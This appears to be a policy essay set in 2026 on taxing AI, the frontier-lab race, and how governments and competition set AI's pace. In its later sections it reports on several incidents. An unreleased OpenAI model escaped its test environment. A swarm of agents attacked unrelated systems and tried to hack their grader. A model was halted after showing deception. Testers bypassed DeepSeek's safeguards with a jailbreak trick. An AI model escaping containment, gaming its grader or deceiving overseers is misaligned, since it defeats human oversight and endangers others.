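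Customer service is a bad case for workers, because cheaper answers will not lead customers to ask many more billing questions. Software development may be a better one, since companies have long lists of programs they want. The factory evidence cannot settle either case, because the machines studied could not do office work by themselves.

A direct test would use differences in the price of AI that are unrelated to how promising it is. Some American states charge sales tax on cloud software and others do not, so when a state starts charging it, economists could compare jobs at companies there with jobs at similar companies elsewhere. They would also have to count jobs at those companies' competitors. If cheaper AI increased total employment, software's tax advantage would mostly waste revenue, but if it reduced employment, the advantage would cause the harm that Acemoglu and his coauthors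 describe.

### Whether to steer AI or share its profits

Even if the tax system favors automation, that might not justify steering technology. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the common view among economists that society should adopt whatever raises output and help those who lose out with redistribution and training. On this view, higher output can make everyone better off, while a policy that holds back a productive machine reduces output.

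The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue for steering technology when redistribution is costly or unreliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one tool would bring its owners $400 and take $300 from workers, while a second would bring each group $30. The first tool adds more in total, $100 against $60. But taxes discourage work and investment, and programs need staff, so getting $1 to a worker costs more than $1. If it costs $1.10, fully compensating the workers takes $330 and leaves a gain of $70, which is still more than the second tool's $60. If it costs $1.30, compensation takes $390 and leaves only $10. The second tool is better whenever the extra cost is above about 13 cents per dollar.

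The compensation may also never arrive, because the owners of the first tool will have $400 to oppose the tax with, and a later government can cancel a program more easily than it can take away a useful skill. This argument has some force, but policies that steer technology are also open to lobbying and repeal. They also require someone to identify the second tool in advance, which Gans doubts anyone can do.

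In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) set out the case for letting AI increase production first and redistributing the gains afterward. In their model, AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace, such as data analysts, while the wages of the people needed to build it grow faster than the economy. The government taxes the AI builders and pays the workers whose wages have fallen, without limiting the use of AI.

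If the aim is only to keep those workers as well off as before, the tax rate first rises and then falls, because a small share of a very large income is eventually enough. If the aim is to share the gains equally, the rate has to keep rising as AI improves. If one company monopolizes AI, a tax on its profits could not fund the compensation at first, because workers' losses initially grow faster than profits.

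The model makes redistribution look better than it is, because people in it work just as much however heavily the government taxes them. Transferring a dollar therefore costs exactly a dollar, so the model leaves out the problem that Korinek and Stiglitz raise. But they also recognize a limit to their case for steering. If machines could do nearly everything more cheaply than people, no choice of technology would keep wages high, and people would have to rely mostly on redistribution for their income.

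A tax on AI can discourage automation or pay for redistribution, but it is hard to design one tax that does both. If companies avoid the tax by keeping their workers, it has succeeded in discouraging automation but raises little money. A tax meant to pay for redistribution should therefore change companies' behavior as little as possible.

### Taxing tokens

AI companies usually charge business customers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax on that charge. The user's country would collect the tax, so a company could not escape it by moving its servers abroad.

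Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that one business buys from another. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that a tax on inputs builds up as a product passes through several companies, so the final burden depends on the number of production stages. The exemption avoids this problem, but it also means that an employer who replaced a call center with a chatbot would pay no tax on the chatbot. The tax might raise revenue, but it would do almost nothing to make employers keep their workers.

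A bill in the House of Representatives would tax large AI companies instead. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that they would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. These rates would apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent and would increase as it rises above that level. The money would fund jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

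If AI companies passed the full amount of a 2 percent tax on to customers, the $60,500 software in the earlier example would cost about $1,200 more. The tax system favors the software by about $20,000, so removing that advantage would take a tax of about 33 percent. The bill would therefore help workers mainly through how the government used the revenue. If cheaper AI brought the software's price down to $5,000, even a 100 percent tax would not change the employer's decision. There would also be less reason to change that decision, because the software would then save real resources.

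Token taxes are hard to check because the provider counts the tokens, and a customer who sees only the final answer cannot tell how many the model used. The same sentence also produces a different number of tokens depending on the model and the language. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to verify the count from outside, though this check is less independent when the cloud company also develops the model, as Google does. If verification failed, the government would presume an average level of use, and as a last resort auditors would examine the model's internal workings.

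A company could avoid the tax by downloading an open model and running it on its own computers, because there would be no bill to tax. Irwin and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Providers could also sell AI as part of a larger software package and assign most of the price to the rest of the package.

Taxing chips or data centers would cover companies that run their own models. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht distinguishes this tax on the stock of computing equipment from a tax on its use. The equipment is easy to count, but companies can put it in another country and rent it to users over the internet. Albrecht regards an equipment tax as basically a tax on capital, and the Cato Institute argues that workers pay for capital taxes through lower investment and wages. Whether workers would pay for this one again depends on whether the equipment makes them more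 useful or replaces them.

### Taxing automated tasks

An automation tax would charge firms for replacing workers. In the version in *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm pays for the sales its rivals lose because the workers it replaced spend less. Suppose automating a job removes $10,000 of spending that five equal firms would have shared. The firm that automates loses $2,000 of sales itself and its rivals lose the other $8,000, so the tax would be $8,000.

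Unlike a token tax, a tax on automated tasks would directly affect the choice between a worker and a machine. But a tax office would have to know which tasks each firm had automated. A firm that lays off 50 people after buying software is a fairly clear case, but one that doesn't replace people who leave is harder to detect. A start-up that uses AI from its first day has never had a worker to replace, so a tax on layoffs would favor it over an older competitor that does the same work with some people. Companies could also avoid the tax by buying the finished service from a country without one.

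Zwick expects firms to find ways around an automation tax, as they did with an earlier tax break. When Congress allowed faster write-offs for equipment, a new kind of consultant began helping companies relabel parts of their buildings as equipment. These consultants now have a professional society and a code of ethics. An automation tax would require a harder distinction, between programs that replace an accountant and programs that help one.

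### A tax that follows wages

The law professors Choi and Connell, in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, start from the fact that nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly help them. In their model, a tax that suits one future does great damage in the other. They propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidizing it when real wages rise. Congress would first equalize the existing taxes on labor and capital. It would then create a national sales tax on the use of AI, whose rate an independent body would adjust according to AI's effect on wages or unemployment.

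For example, the tax rate might be 2 percent for every 1 percent that real wages fall. A 3 percent fall would bring a 6 percent tax, and a 3 percent rise would bring a 6 percent subsidy. Legislators who disagree about AI could all vote for such a rule, since each side expects to be right about wages. The rule also avoids much of Gans's objection, because no official has to predict which tools will help.

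It would be hard for the independent body to separate AI's effect on wages from other causes, and economists already disagree about this. Real wages can fall because of an oil shock or a recession, and a tax on AI would not help with either. Average wages can also rise while translators or junior programmers lose their careers, and the rule would then subsidize the technology that replaced them.

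No single company could influence the national wage figures enough to change its own rate, which is an advantage over an automation tax. Companies could avoid the sales tax in the same ways as a token tax, by running their own models or hiding AI in other products. Under the subsidy, the government would pay part of every AI bill, so a provider and a customer could agree to generate useless text at a high price and share the government's payment.

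### When manual work starts to pay better

A third approach bases the tax on how AI affects one group of workers compared with another. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, divide workers into cognitive and manual. The government wants to tax the better-paid group to help the other, but it can observe only what people earn. Better-paid workers can avoid the tax by working fewer hours so that they earn no more than the other group. This becomes less attractive as the difference in hourly pay shrinks, because they would have to work nearly as much as before to earn that income.

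The model by Growiec and colleagues assumes that AI lowers the pay of cognitive workers relative to manual workers. As long as the government needs to tax cognitive workers to help manual ones, AI narrows the pay gap and makes redistribution easier, so the best policy is to subsidize AI. If AI continues to improve, cognitive pay may fall so far that the government wants to tax manual workers to help cognitive ones. More AI then widens the gap, so the best policy is to tax it. The turning point comes when cognitive workers start to consider moving to manual jobs. A universal basic income would not change the result.

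They think this point could come soon. Until then, however, their model supports a subsidy for AI, so it is hard to cite in favor of an immediate tax. The model also leaves out much of what worries other economists. It has no unemployment or retraining, and workers cannot change from one type to the other.

Government statistics on pay and on moves between occupations could show the turning point approaching. Collecting the tax would be harder, because the model's recommended policy after the turning point is to tax AI while subsidizing other capital. The same server can run both AI and payroll software, and its owner would gain by reporting only the payroll software. The model also leaves out foreign countries, but cognitive work is easy to send over the internet, so a tax on AI equipment in one country would push the equipment abroad unless the tax also covered imported AI services.

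### What legislatures have passed

Token taxes, automation taxes and wage-indexed AI taxes still appear to be only proposals. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, mention two measures that come close to such taxes. Virginia's legislature approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centers use. This tax raises the cost of AI whether the AI helps workers or replaces them. South Korea's measure, which many people call the first robot tax, concerned a tax credit for companies that invest in automation, and the country never taxed the robots themselves.

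There are many other bills. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in them. This would change who profits from AI far more than how employers use it. An AI tax is also easier to pass through Congress than most regulation because, as Faivre and Cen note, major tax bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority.

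Cutting the tax on labor would do more for the worker in the software example than the House bill's token tax, and would not require anyone to define AI. The cut that Acemoglu and colleagues consider, from 25.5 to 21.09 percent, would reduce the cost of the worker by about $4,500 a year, compared with the $1,200 that a 2 percent token tax would add to the cost of the software. But about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to Ramzanali, so Congress would have to replace a lot of revenue.

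In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest that taxes on consumption could become the main source of revenue if AI displaces labor. This would make public finances less dependent on wages but would not treat workers and software equally. If a consumption tax added 25 percent to prices, the worker would need $75,000 to buy what $60,000 buys now, while investors in the software would still accept a 5 percent return. A higher tax on capital would treat the two more equally, but whether it would help workers depends on how easily capital can move elsewhere and how easily AI can replace them.

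## Whether competition or public policy sets the pace of AI

Taxes mainly affect the employers who buy AI. How fast AI improves depends more on the frontier labs, and many people who run those labs say competition keeps any one of them from slowing down. If they are right, a government might be able to redirect AI but not slow it down.

### The case for taking the race as given

In July 2026, employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that eventually had 1,171 signatures. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration.

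Competition puts pressure on AI companies not to slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that stopped for six months would probably come back behind its rivals. Its customers can switch models easily, and researchers who want to work on the most capable systems might leave. It would also have trouble catching up, because labs now use their best models to help build the next ones. The pause would hardly make the world safer, since the other labs would have carried on.

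A careful lab that fell behind would lose influence as well as money. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how Anthropic tries to start what he calls a Race to the Top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This tactic works best for the company in the lead, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

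In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley gives the argument some rough numbers. If AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60 percent chance when anyone else does, then Anthropic should not stop alone. That conclusion depends on Anthropic having little effect on the others. Suppose it has a one-in-three chance of getting there first. Staying in the race then raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 percent to about 67. But if its presence makes the other labs hurry, and that lowers their chance from 60 to 50 percent, the overall chance is 60 percent, the same as if Anthropic had stopped. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic draws its rivals toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and that those practices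 are still far from good enough.

The argument about countries is the one that persuades governments. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on American and Chinese leadership in AI, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it does not, and Chinese labs are nearly level. Anthropic fears that the Chinese government would then use AI to automate surveillance and repression, break into foreign computer networks and strengthen its army.

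Anthropic also argues that a close race pressures labs to skip tests and makes governments hesitate to regulate. It points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. American government testers found that a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when they used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

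Several decisions about AI development and regulation depend on these arguments. Anthropic keeps building frontier models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked only about a pause coordinated with rivals. The White House cites the US lead over China as its reason for regulating AI as little as possible.

The competition argument supports a weaker conclusion than some of its proponents suggest. It gives a lab or a country a reason not to stop, but a leader can slow down somewhat and stay ahead. Amodei himself thinks that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

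Anthropic's account of how Chinese labs keep up also weakens the fear that they would overtake American labs that slowed down. The company credits the Chinese labs' talent, but attributes much of their success to smuggled or rented American chips and to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Suppose Chinese models are eight months behind and American labs take a year to make six months' worth of progress. A Chinese lab that did all its own research at the old speed would close the gap to two months. One that depended entirely on distillation would have less to copy, and would stay behind however slowly the Americans went, because copying can't take it past the models it copies. The danger of slowing down therefore depends on how much Chinese progress is homegrown, which nobody outside those labs knows very well.

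### What governments add to the race

Private companies fund most of the AI race. The Next Web (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed that much by late October. The total covers data centers, equipment and energy, but also leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Governments spend far less. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, together less than 0.03 percent of $3 trillion.

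Budgets are a poor measure of influence, though, because a permit costs a government almost nothing and can hold up a data center worth billions. A better measure is how much later a lab would reach a given amount of computing power if the government changed its policy. If K₀ is the computing power the lab has under present policy, K₁ is what it would have under the new policy, and T is the time its computing power takes to double, the delay is

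$$D = T \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{K_0}{K_1}\right)$$

The table applies this to five changes, assuming computing power doubles every 12 months and the lab's budget stays the same. The sizes of the changes are also assumptions, chosen only to show which kinds of policy matter most.

| Change in policy | Assumed effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Congress ends the immediate write-off | Costs rise 2.3 percent | 0.4 months |
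| Electricity becomes 50 percent more expensive | Costs rise 5 percent | 0.8 months |
| States tax data-center equipment like other goods | Costs rise 6 percent | 1.0 month |
| Local governments refuse permits | 20 percent less computing power | 3.9 months |
| The government restricts chips | 50 percent less computing power | 12 months |

Most American states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax. These exemptions cost the states a lot of revenue, but ending them everywhere would delay a lab by only about a month. Ending one state's exemption would do even less, since companies could build in the next state. All three changes in cost together would delay a lab by a little over two months. The delay would happen only once, and computing power would then double as quickly as before. So subsidies make the race somewhat cheaper for the companies, but they do not set its pace.

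Permission to build matters more. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers, while many local governments were becoming less welcoming. By September 2026, electricity bills, land and jobs had made AI's expansion an issue in the midterm elections, according to an essay published by Huxiu. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, a newsletter by Linford (2026), reports that the Nasdaq 100 share index lost about $1.8 trillion in value after votes on data centers in early November. Share prices fall for many reasons, but this drop suggests that some of the $3 trillion depends on voters' consent.

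The table probably overstates how much AI itself would slow down, because labs also improve their methods and can get more from the chips they have. Anthropic replies that finding better methods takes a lot of computing power too.

The effect of liability is harder to express in months. Suppose a lab runs a 0.1 percent risk each year of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $10 billion a year. A court cannot take more from a company than the company is worth. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. A lab worth that much would face an expected loss of at most $1.3 billion a year, so it would have no financial reason to care about the other 87 percent of the harm. Strict liability would make labs more careful about ordinary accidents, but it can't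 do much to prevent the worst ones. Amodei wants Congress to keep existing liability and add regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees.

Competition law may do more than any subsidy to keep the AI race going. An agreement between rivals to delay their products can be illegal, because cartels use such agreements to raise prices. Amodei says that, for this reason, some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Altman has answered that OpenAI can work on safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption. That is true of OpenAI's own precautions, but a joint limit on how fast the labs train new models would carry more legal risk. To this extent, the pressure that the labs attribute to the market comes from a law that Congress could change.

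### A rule about renting chips

The United States has already tried to do to China what the last row of the table describes. American export controls keep the best AI chips from Chinese buyers, and Chinese factories cannot yet make equivalents. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will supply 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But the controls covered the sale of chips, not their use over the internet, so Alibaba and ByteDance were able to train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

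A new rule is meant to close this loophole. Since November 19, 2026, advanced chips have needed a license if they are for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot, a Chinese lab, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to such data centers entirely.

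If each release brought as large an improvement as before, Moonshot would be advancing half as fast. A lab eight months behind that slowed down this much would be 14 months behind after a year, provided the leaders kept their speed. That is within the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for, so the rule could have a large effect.

This is still a forecast, and it comes from people with a stake in it. Moonshot might exaggerate the damage to excuse late releases, or its sources might want the rule softened. Moonshot may also keep some of its access, because the government can grant licenses and some data centers will evade the rule. The time between releases is also an imperfect measure of progress, since a lab can release less often but improve its models more each time.

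The rule will be a good test if researchers measure how fast Chinese labs' models improve on independent tests in the year before it and the year after. They could compare labs that rent much of their computing power abroad with labs that train mostly at home. If the labs that rent abroad slow down much more than the others, the rule is the likely cause. This comparison also helps to separate the rule's effect from that of the American crackdown on distillation, which began at about the same time, but only if both groups relied equally on distillation.

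A clear slowdown at Moonshot would refute the claim that governments cannot control the pace of AI at all. But it would not show that the United States can slow the frontier, because Moonshot is a follower that depends on another country's chips. American labs depend on much the same chip makers, however, so the United States could similarly restrict its own labs' access to chips. It has restricted chips only to stay ahead. Even so, a longer lead could make a slowdown at home easier to accept. Dearnaley suspects that Anthropic has become more willing to slow down partly because Chinese labs are falling behind.

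### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, people inside the labs publicly asked for a slower race. In June, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). A statement by AI employees followed in late July and had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) described it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately, which do not exist yet. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. One signer, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

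OpenAI slowed down on its own in August. It paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing it, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that month to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that there was no formal agreement, but that the White House planned to vet frontier models before wide release.

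The lull had ended by early September. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so high that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. At about the same time, Altman told employees that he was open to a voluntary pause if rivals joined in, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI was worried about safety but also short of computers, so a pause might have set it back less than usual.

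In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) argued that the labs must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an alarming incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

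Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He says an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with the same access as employees, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, but the limits on speed would have to wait for others.

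*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too. He said the change would have a downside but be worth it, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Elon Musk also agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported stricter safety standards.

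Skeptics saw other motives. The essay in Huxiu suggests that OpenAI wanted relief from the cost of the race, that Musk wanted time to catch up, and that Anthropic wanted its own practices to become the industry's rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race as it prepared to go public. He thinks regulators should set the pace instead of chief executives. These motives are plausible, but rivals should find it easier to agree on a joint slowdown if they would all gain from it, whatever their reasons.

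President Trump rejected the idea two days after the essay appeared, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and that Congress was too divided to act without him. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic".

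The White House was willing to help the labs watch for danger, but not to limit their speed. Later in September it agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei says it also issued an accord on superintelligence that advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Google, Meta and OpenAI backed the accord, according to Auton AI News' *This Week in AI* (2026).

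Meanwhile the labs kept releasing models. In the last two weeks of September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, according to the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026). Most of these were cheaper or mid-sized models, which a lab could release while holding back its most advanced work. Auton AI News reports that OpenAI did halt one larger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after finding signs of deception. But in November the labs released new frontier models too. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI, and two models from Google. According to Linford, evaluators concluded that Anthropic's pace of development had doubled.

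By then, both Anthropic and OpenAI had outside evaluators working inside their companies. On November 30 Amodei announced two further steps. Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. He wrote that the delay gave Anthropic time to improve the security and alignment of its models and was not a response to any incident.

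On the same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They still called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they praised competition for preventing a concentration of power.

### Was anything slower by December?

The labs slowed particular projects, but there is no sign that AI as a whole slowed. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, a full year would bring two years' worth of progress at the old speed. Stopping all work for six weeks of that year would still leave about 21 months' worth. The actual delay affects only pretraining, so it reduces progress by less than a full stop would. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later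 stages of training anyway. Nobody outside the company can tell yet, though its embedded evaluators might be able to.

These events fit the view that people choose the pace of AI. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August and Anthropic postponed its next model in November, though neither had to. The White House also made a choice when it turned down the AI companies' unusual request to limit their speed. Vice President JD Vance described the companies as "begging the government to regulate them", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

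The same events fit the view that nobody can choose the pace alone. Both labs kept releasing models, and Anthropic's delay was short compared with the few months that usually separate it from its rivals. Anthropic's own figures suggest how much competition limits it. Amodei wants a law that would make every lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, as Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. On its own, Anthropic will wait 14. If both numbers are sincere, it is willing to wait four to six times as long when its rivals have to wait too. (It is also easier to propose a strict law than to obey one.)

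The two views are compatible if they are about different actors. A single lab can apparently choose to slow down by a few weeks, but probably not by a year. The government could impose a longer delay on all American labs at once, but it has not tried. How long that delay could be depends on China. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the extra year or two he would like could use up the lead. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research at once to show that the United States is serious about such an agreement.

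Anthropic's delay gives some evidence about how much a lab loses by slowing down alone. According to Parekh, its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to ruin the company. One morning's trading proves little, and more useful evidence will come in 2027. If Anthropic loses customers and senior researchers to labs that did not wait, competitive pressure is as strong as the July statement describes. If it keeps them, or if rivals also announce delays, the labs have more freedom to slow down than they think. Labs will probably announce more delays, and researchers could then compare long ones with short ones.

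A binding law would be a stronger test. California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in labs, and a bill in Congress would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, according to Hashim and colleagues. If a law imposed the 60-day wait and the time between generations of models then grew by about two months, the law would have set the pace. If the time did not grow, the labs would have found a way around the law, for example by relabeling their most useful research tools as something it doesn't cover. If the most advanced training moved abroad, the law would have set the pace only in the country that passed it.

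Chinese labs' behavior during an American delay would show how far national rivalry limits the choice. If their models kept improving at the same rate while American models improved more slowly, the United States would lose its lead in a long delay. If Chinese progress also slowed because the labs had less to copy, the United States could delay longer than the White House assumes.

If China accepted an AI speed limit that inspectors could verify, the White House's response would also help show whether rivalry sets the pace. If the White House agreed to the limit, rivalry was probably what had kept it from slowing down. If it still refused, the government would be choosing a fast pace for its own reasons, such as economic growth or the interests of the companies that have committed $3 trillion.

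## What this means for safety strategies built around a commercial race

Many strategies for preventing an AI catastrophe take a commercial race as given. Economists who model races instead explain why each lab races by what it expects to win or lose. A government can change both, but labs do not always respond as intended.

### More expensive computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy computing power and divide it between making AI more capable and making it safer. Let X_p be the computing power a lab spends on performance and X_s what it spends on safety. Its performance p and safety s are

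$$p = B\,X_p^{\beta} \qquad\qquad s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

A and B measure how good the lab is at each kind of research. If a lab puts 1 percent more computing power into performance, performance rises by β percent, and α is the corresponding percentage for safety. The number θ measures how much harder a more capable AI is to make safe. A 1 percent gain in performance lowers safety by θ percent unless the lab puts more computing power into safety.

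Safety is measured as odds, so s = 19 means odds of 19 to 1 against the lab causing a disaster, which is a 5 percent risk. A lab's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of all the labs' performance. In the main version of the model any lab can cause a disaster, not just the winner. If S is the chance that none of them does, d is what a disaster would cost the lab and r is the price of computing power, each lab tries to maximize

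$$u = S\,q - (1-S)\,d - r\,(X_s + X_p)$$

The winner's prize is worth 1, and nobody collects it if there is a disaster.

Suppose the price of computing power rises and a lab halves its spending on both safety and performance. It does less safety research, but its AI is also less capable and so easier to make safe. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that safety is proportional to X_s^α divided by X_p^(θβ). The higher price therefore makes the AI safer only if θβ is greater than α, meaning that the danger from extra performance grows faster than safety research can offset it.

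The table shows this for an invented case with two identical labs. Both α and β are 0.5, each lab loses as much in a disaster as the prize is worth, and each starts with a 5 percent risk of causing one. The price of computing power then doubles, and each lab buys about half as much.

| θ | Risk of disaster before | Risk of disaster after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 percent | 10.9 percent |
| 1 | 9.8 percent | 9.8 percent |
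| 1.5 | 9.8 percent | 9.0 percent |

If a government doubled the price, the risk would change by about one percentage point at most. Whether it rose or fell would depend on θ, which nobody knows. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they got larger. That is slightly encouraging about chatbots, but it is weak evidence about agents that can act for hours without supervision.

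### Helping the careful lab

People who worry about AI often help the lab they consider most careful by working there, investing in it or recommending its products. In the model, this help is like a subsidy and can backfire.

Suppose θ is 1.5 and one lab, the careful one, would lose twice as much from a disaster as its careless rival. With no subsidy, the risk of disaster is 8.6 percent. If the careful lab gets its computing power at half price, the risk rises to 8.8 percent, because that lab spends part of the savings on performance and its rival takes more risks to keep up. If the careless lab gets the discount instead, the risk is 8.7 percent. The careful lab is then further behind, but it has too much to lose to take many more risks. So in this example it is best to subsidize neither lab and worst to subsidize the careful one.

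These differences are tiny, and they can reverse when the model uses other numbers. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the careful lab is reliably better in one case, when only the winner can cause a disaster and the careful lab's rival thinks safety is trivially easy. They checked their results by solving the model for many sets of numbers but did not prove them. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that strengthening the best lab must make the race safer.

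A very large subsidy can lower the risk even when a smaller one raises it. If the two labs are identical and one gets a 50 percent discount on computing power, the risk rises from 9.8 to 10.0 percent. With a 99 percent discount, it falls to 7.5 percent, because the other lab can barely compete, which lets the favored one be careful. A large enough subsidy brings the risk as close to zero as one likes. However, this assumes that the prize doesn't depend on how capable the winner's AI is. A lab that wanted the most powerful AI possible would use the cheap computing power to build a more capable system. The policy also comes close to creating a monopoly.

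*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were losing a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that they also reacted to what their opponent had just done. People playing a game have much less at stake than a company does, but the result fits the worry that a moderate lead for one lab makes the others more reckless.

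Governments could influence the price and supply of computing power more easily than most other things a lab needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large data centers are easy to detect, that sellers can withhold chips and that only a few companies make the best ones. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy. The possible uses the paper lists for such control include changing the overall pace of AI and giving beneficial projects more computing power than others. The paper also warns that such controls could concentrate power and that better algorithms may gradually make them less effective.

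### Changing the prize and the penalties

Countries, like labs, race harder when the winner gets more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries in which the winner's advantage, W, can vary. A country gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely.

In a simplified version, the countries are equally matched, winning is worth 1, and losing is worth 1 − W. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, so its expected payoff is 1 − W/2. If one races while the other pauses, it is sure to win but has a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves it with nothing, so its expected payoff is 0.85. Racing is better only if W is above 0.3. If W is lower, a selfish country would rather pause, provided it expects the other to pause too.

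An agreement to share the gains could lower W. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal for companies to share extraordinary profits from AI widely, and criticizes most existing models for assuming that the winner takes everything. But the winner might be too powerful for anyone to enforce the agreement, so the loser would have to trust it to keep its promise.

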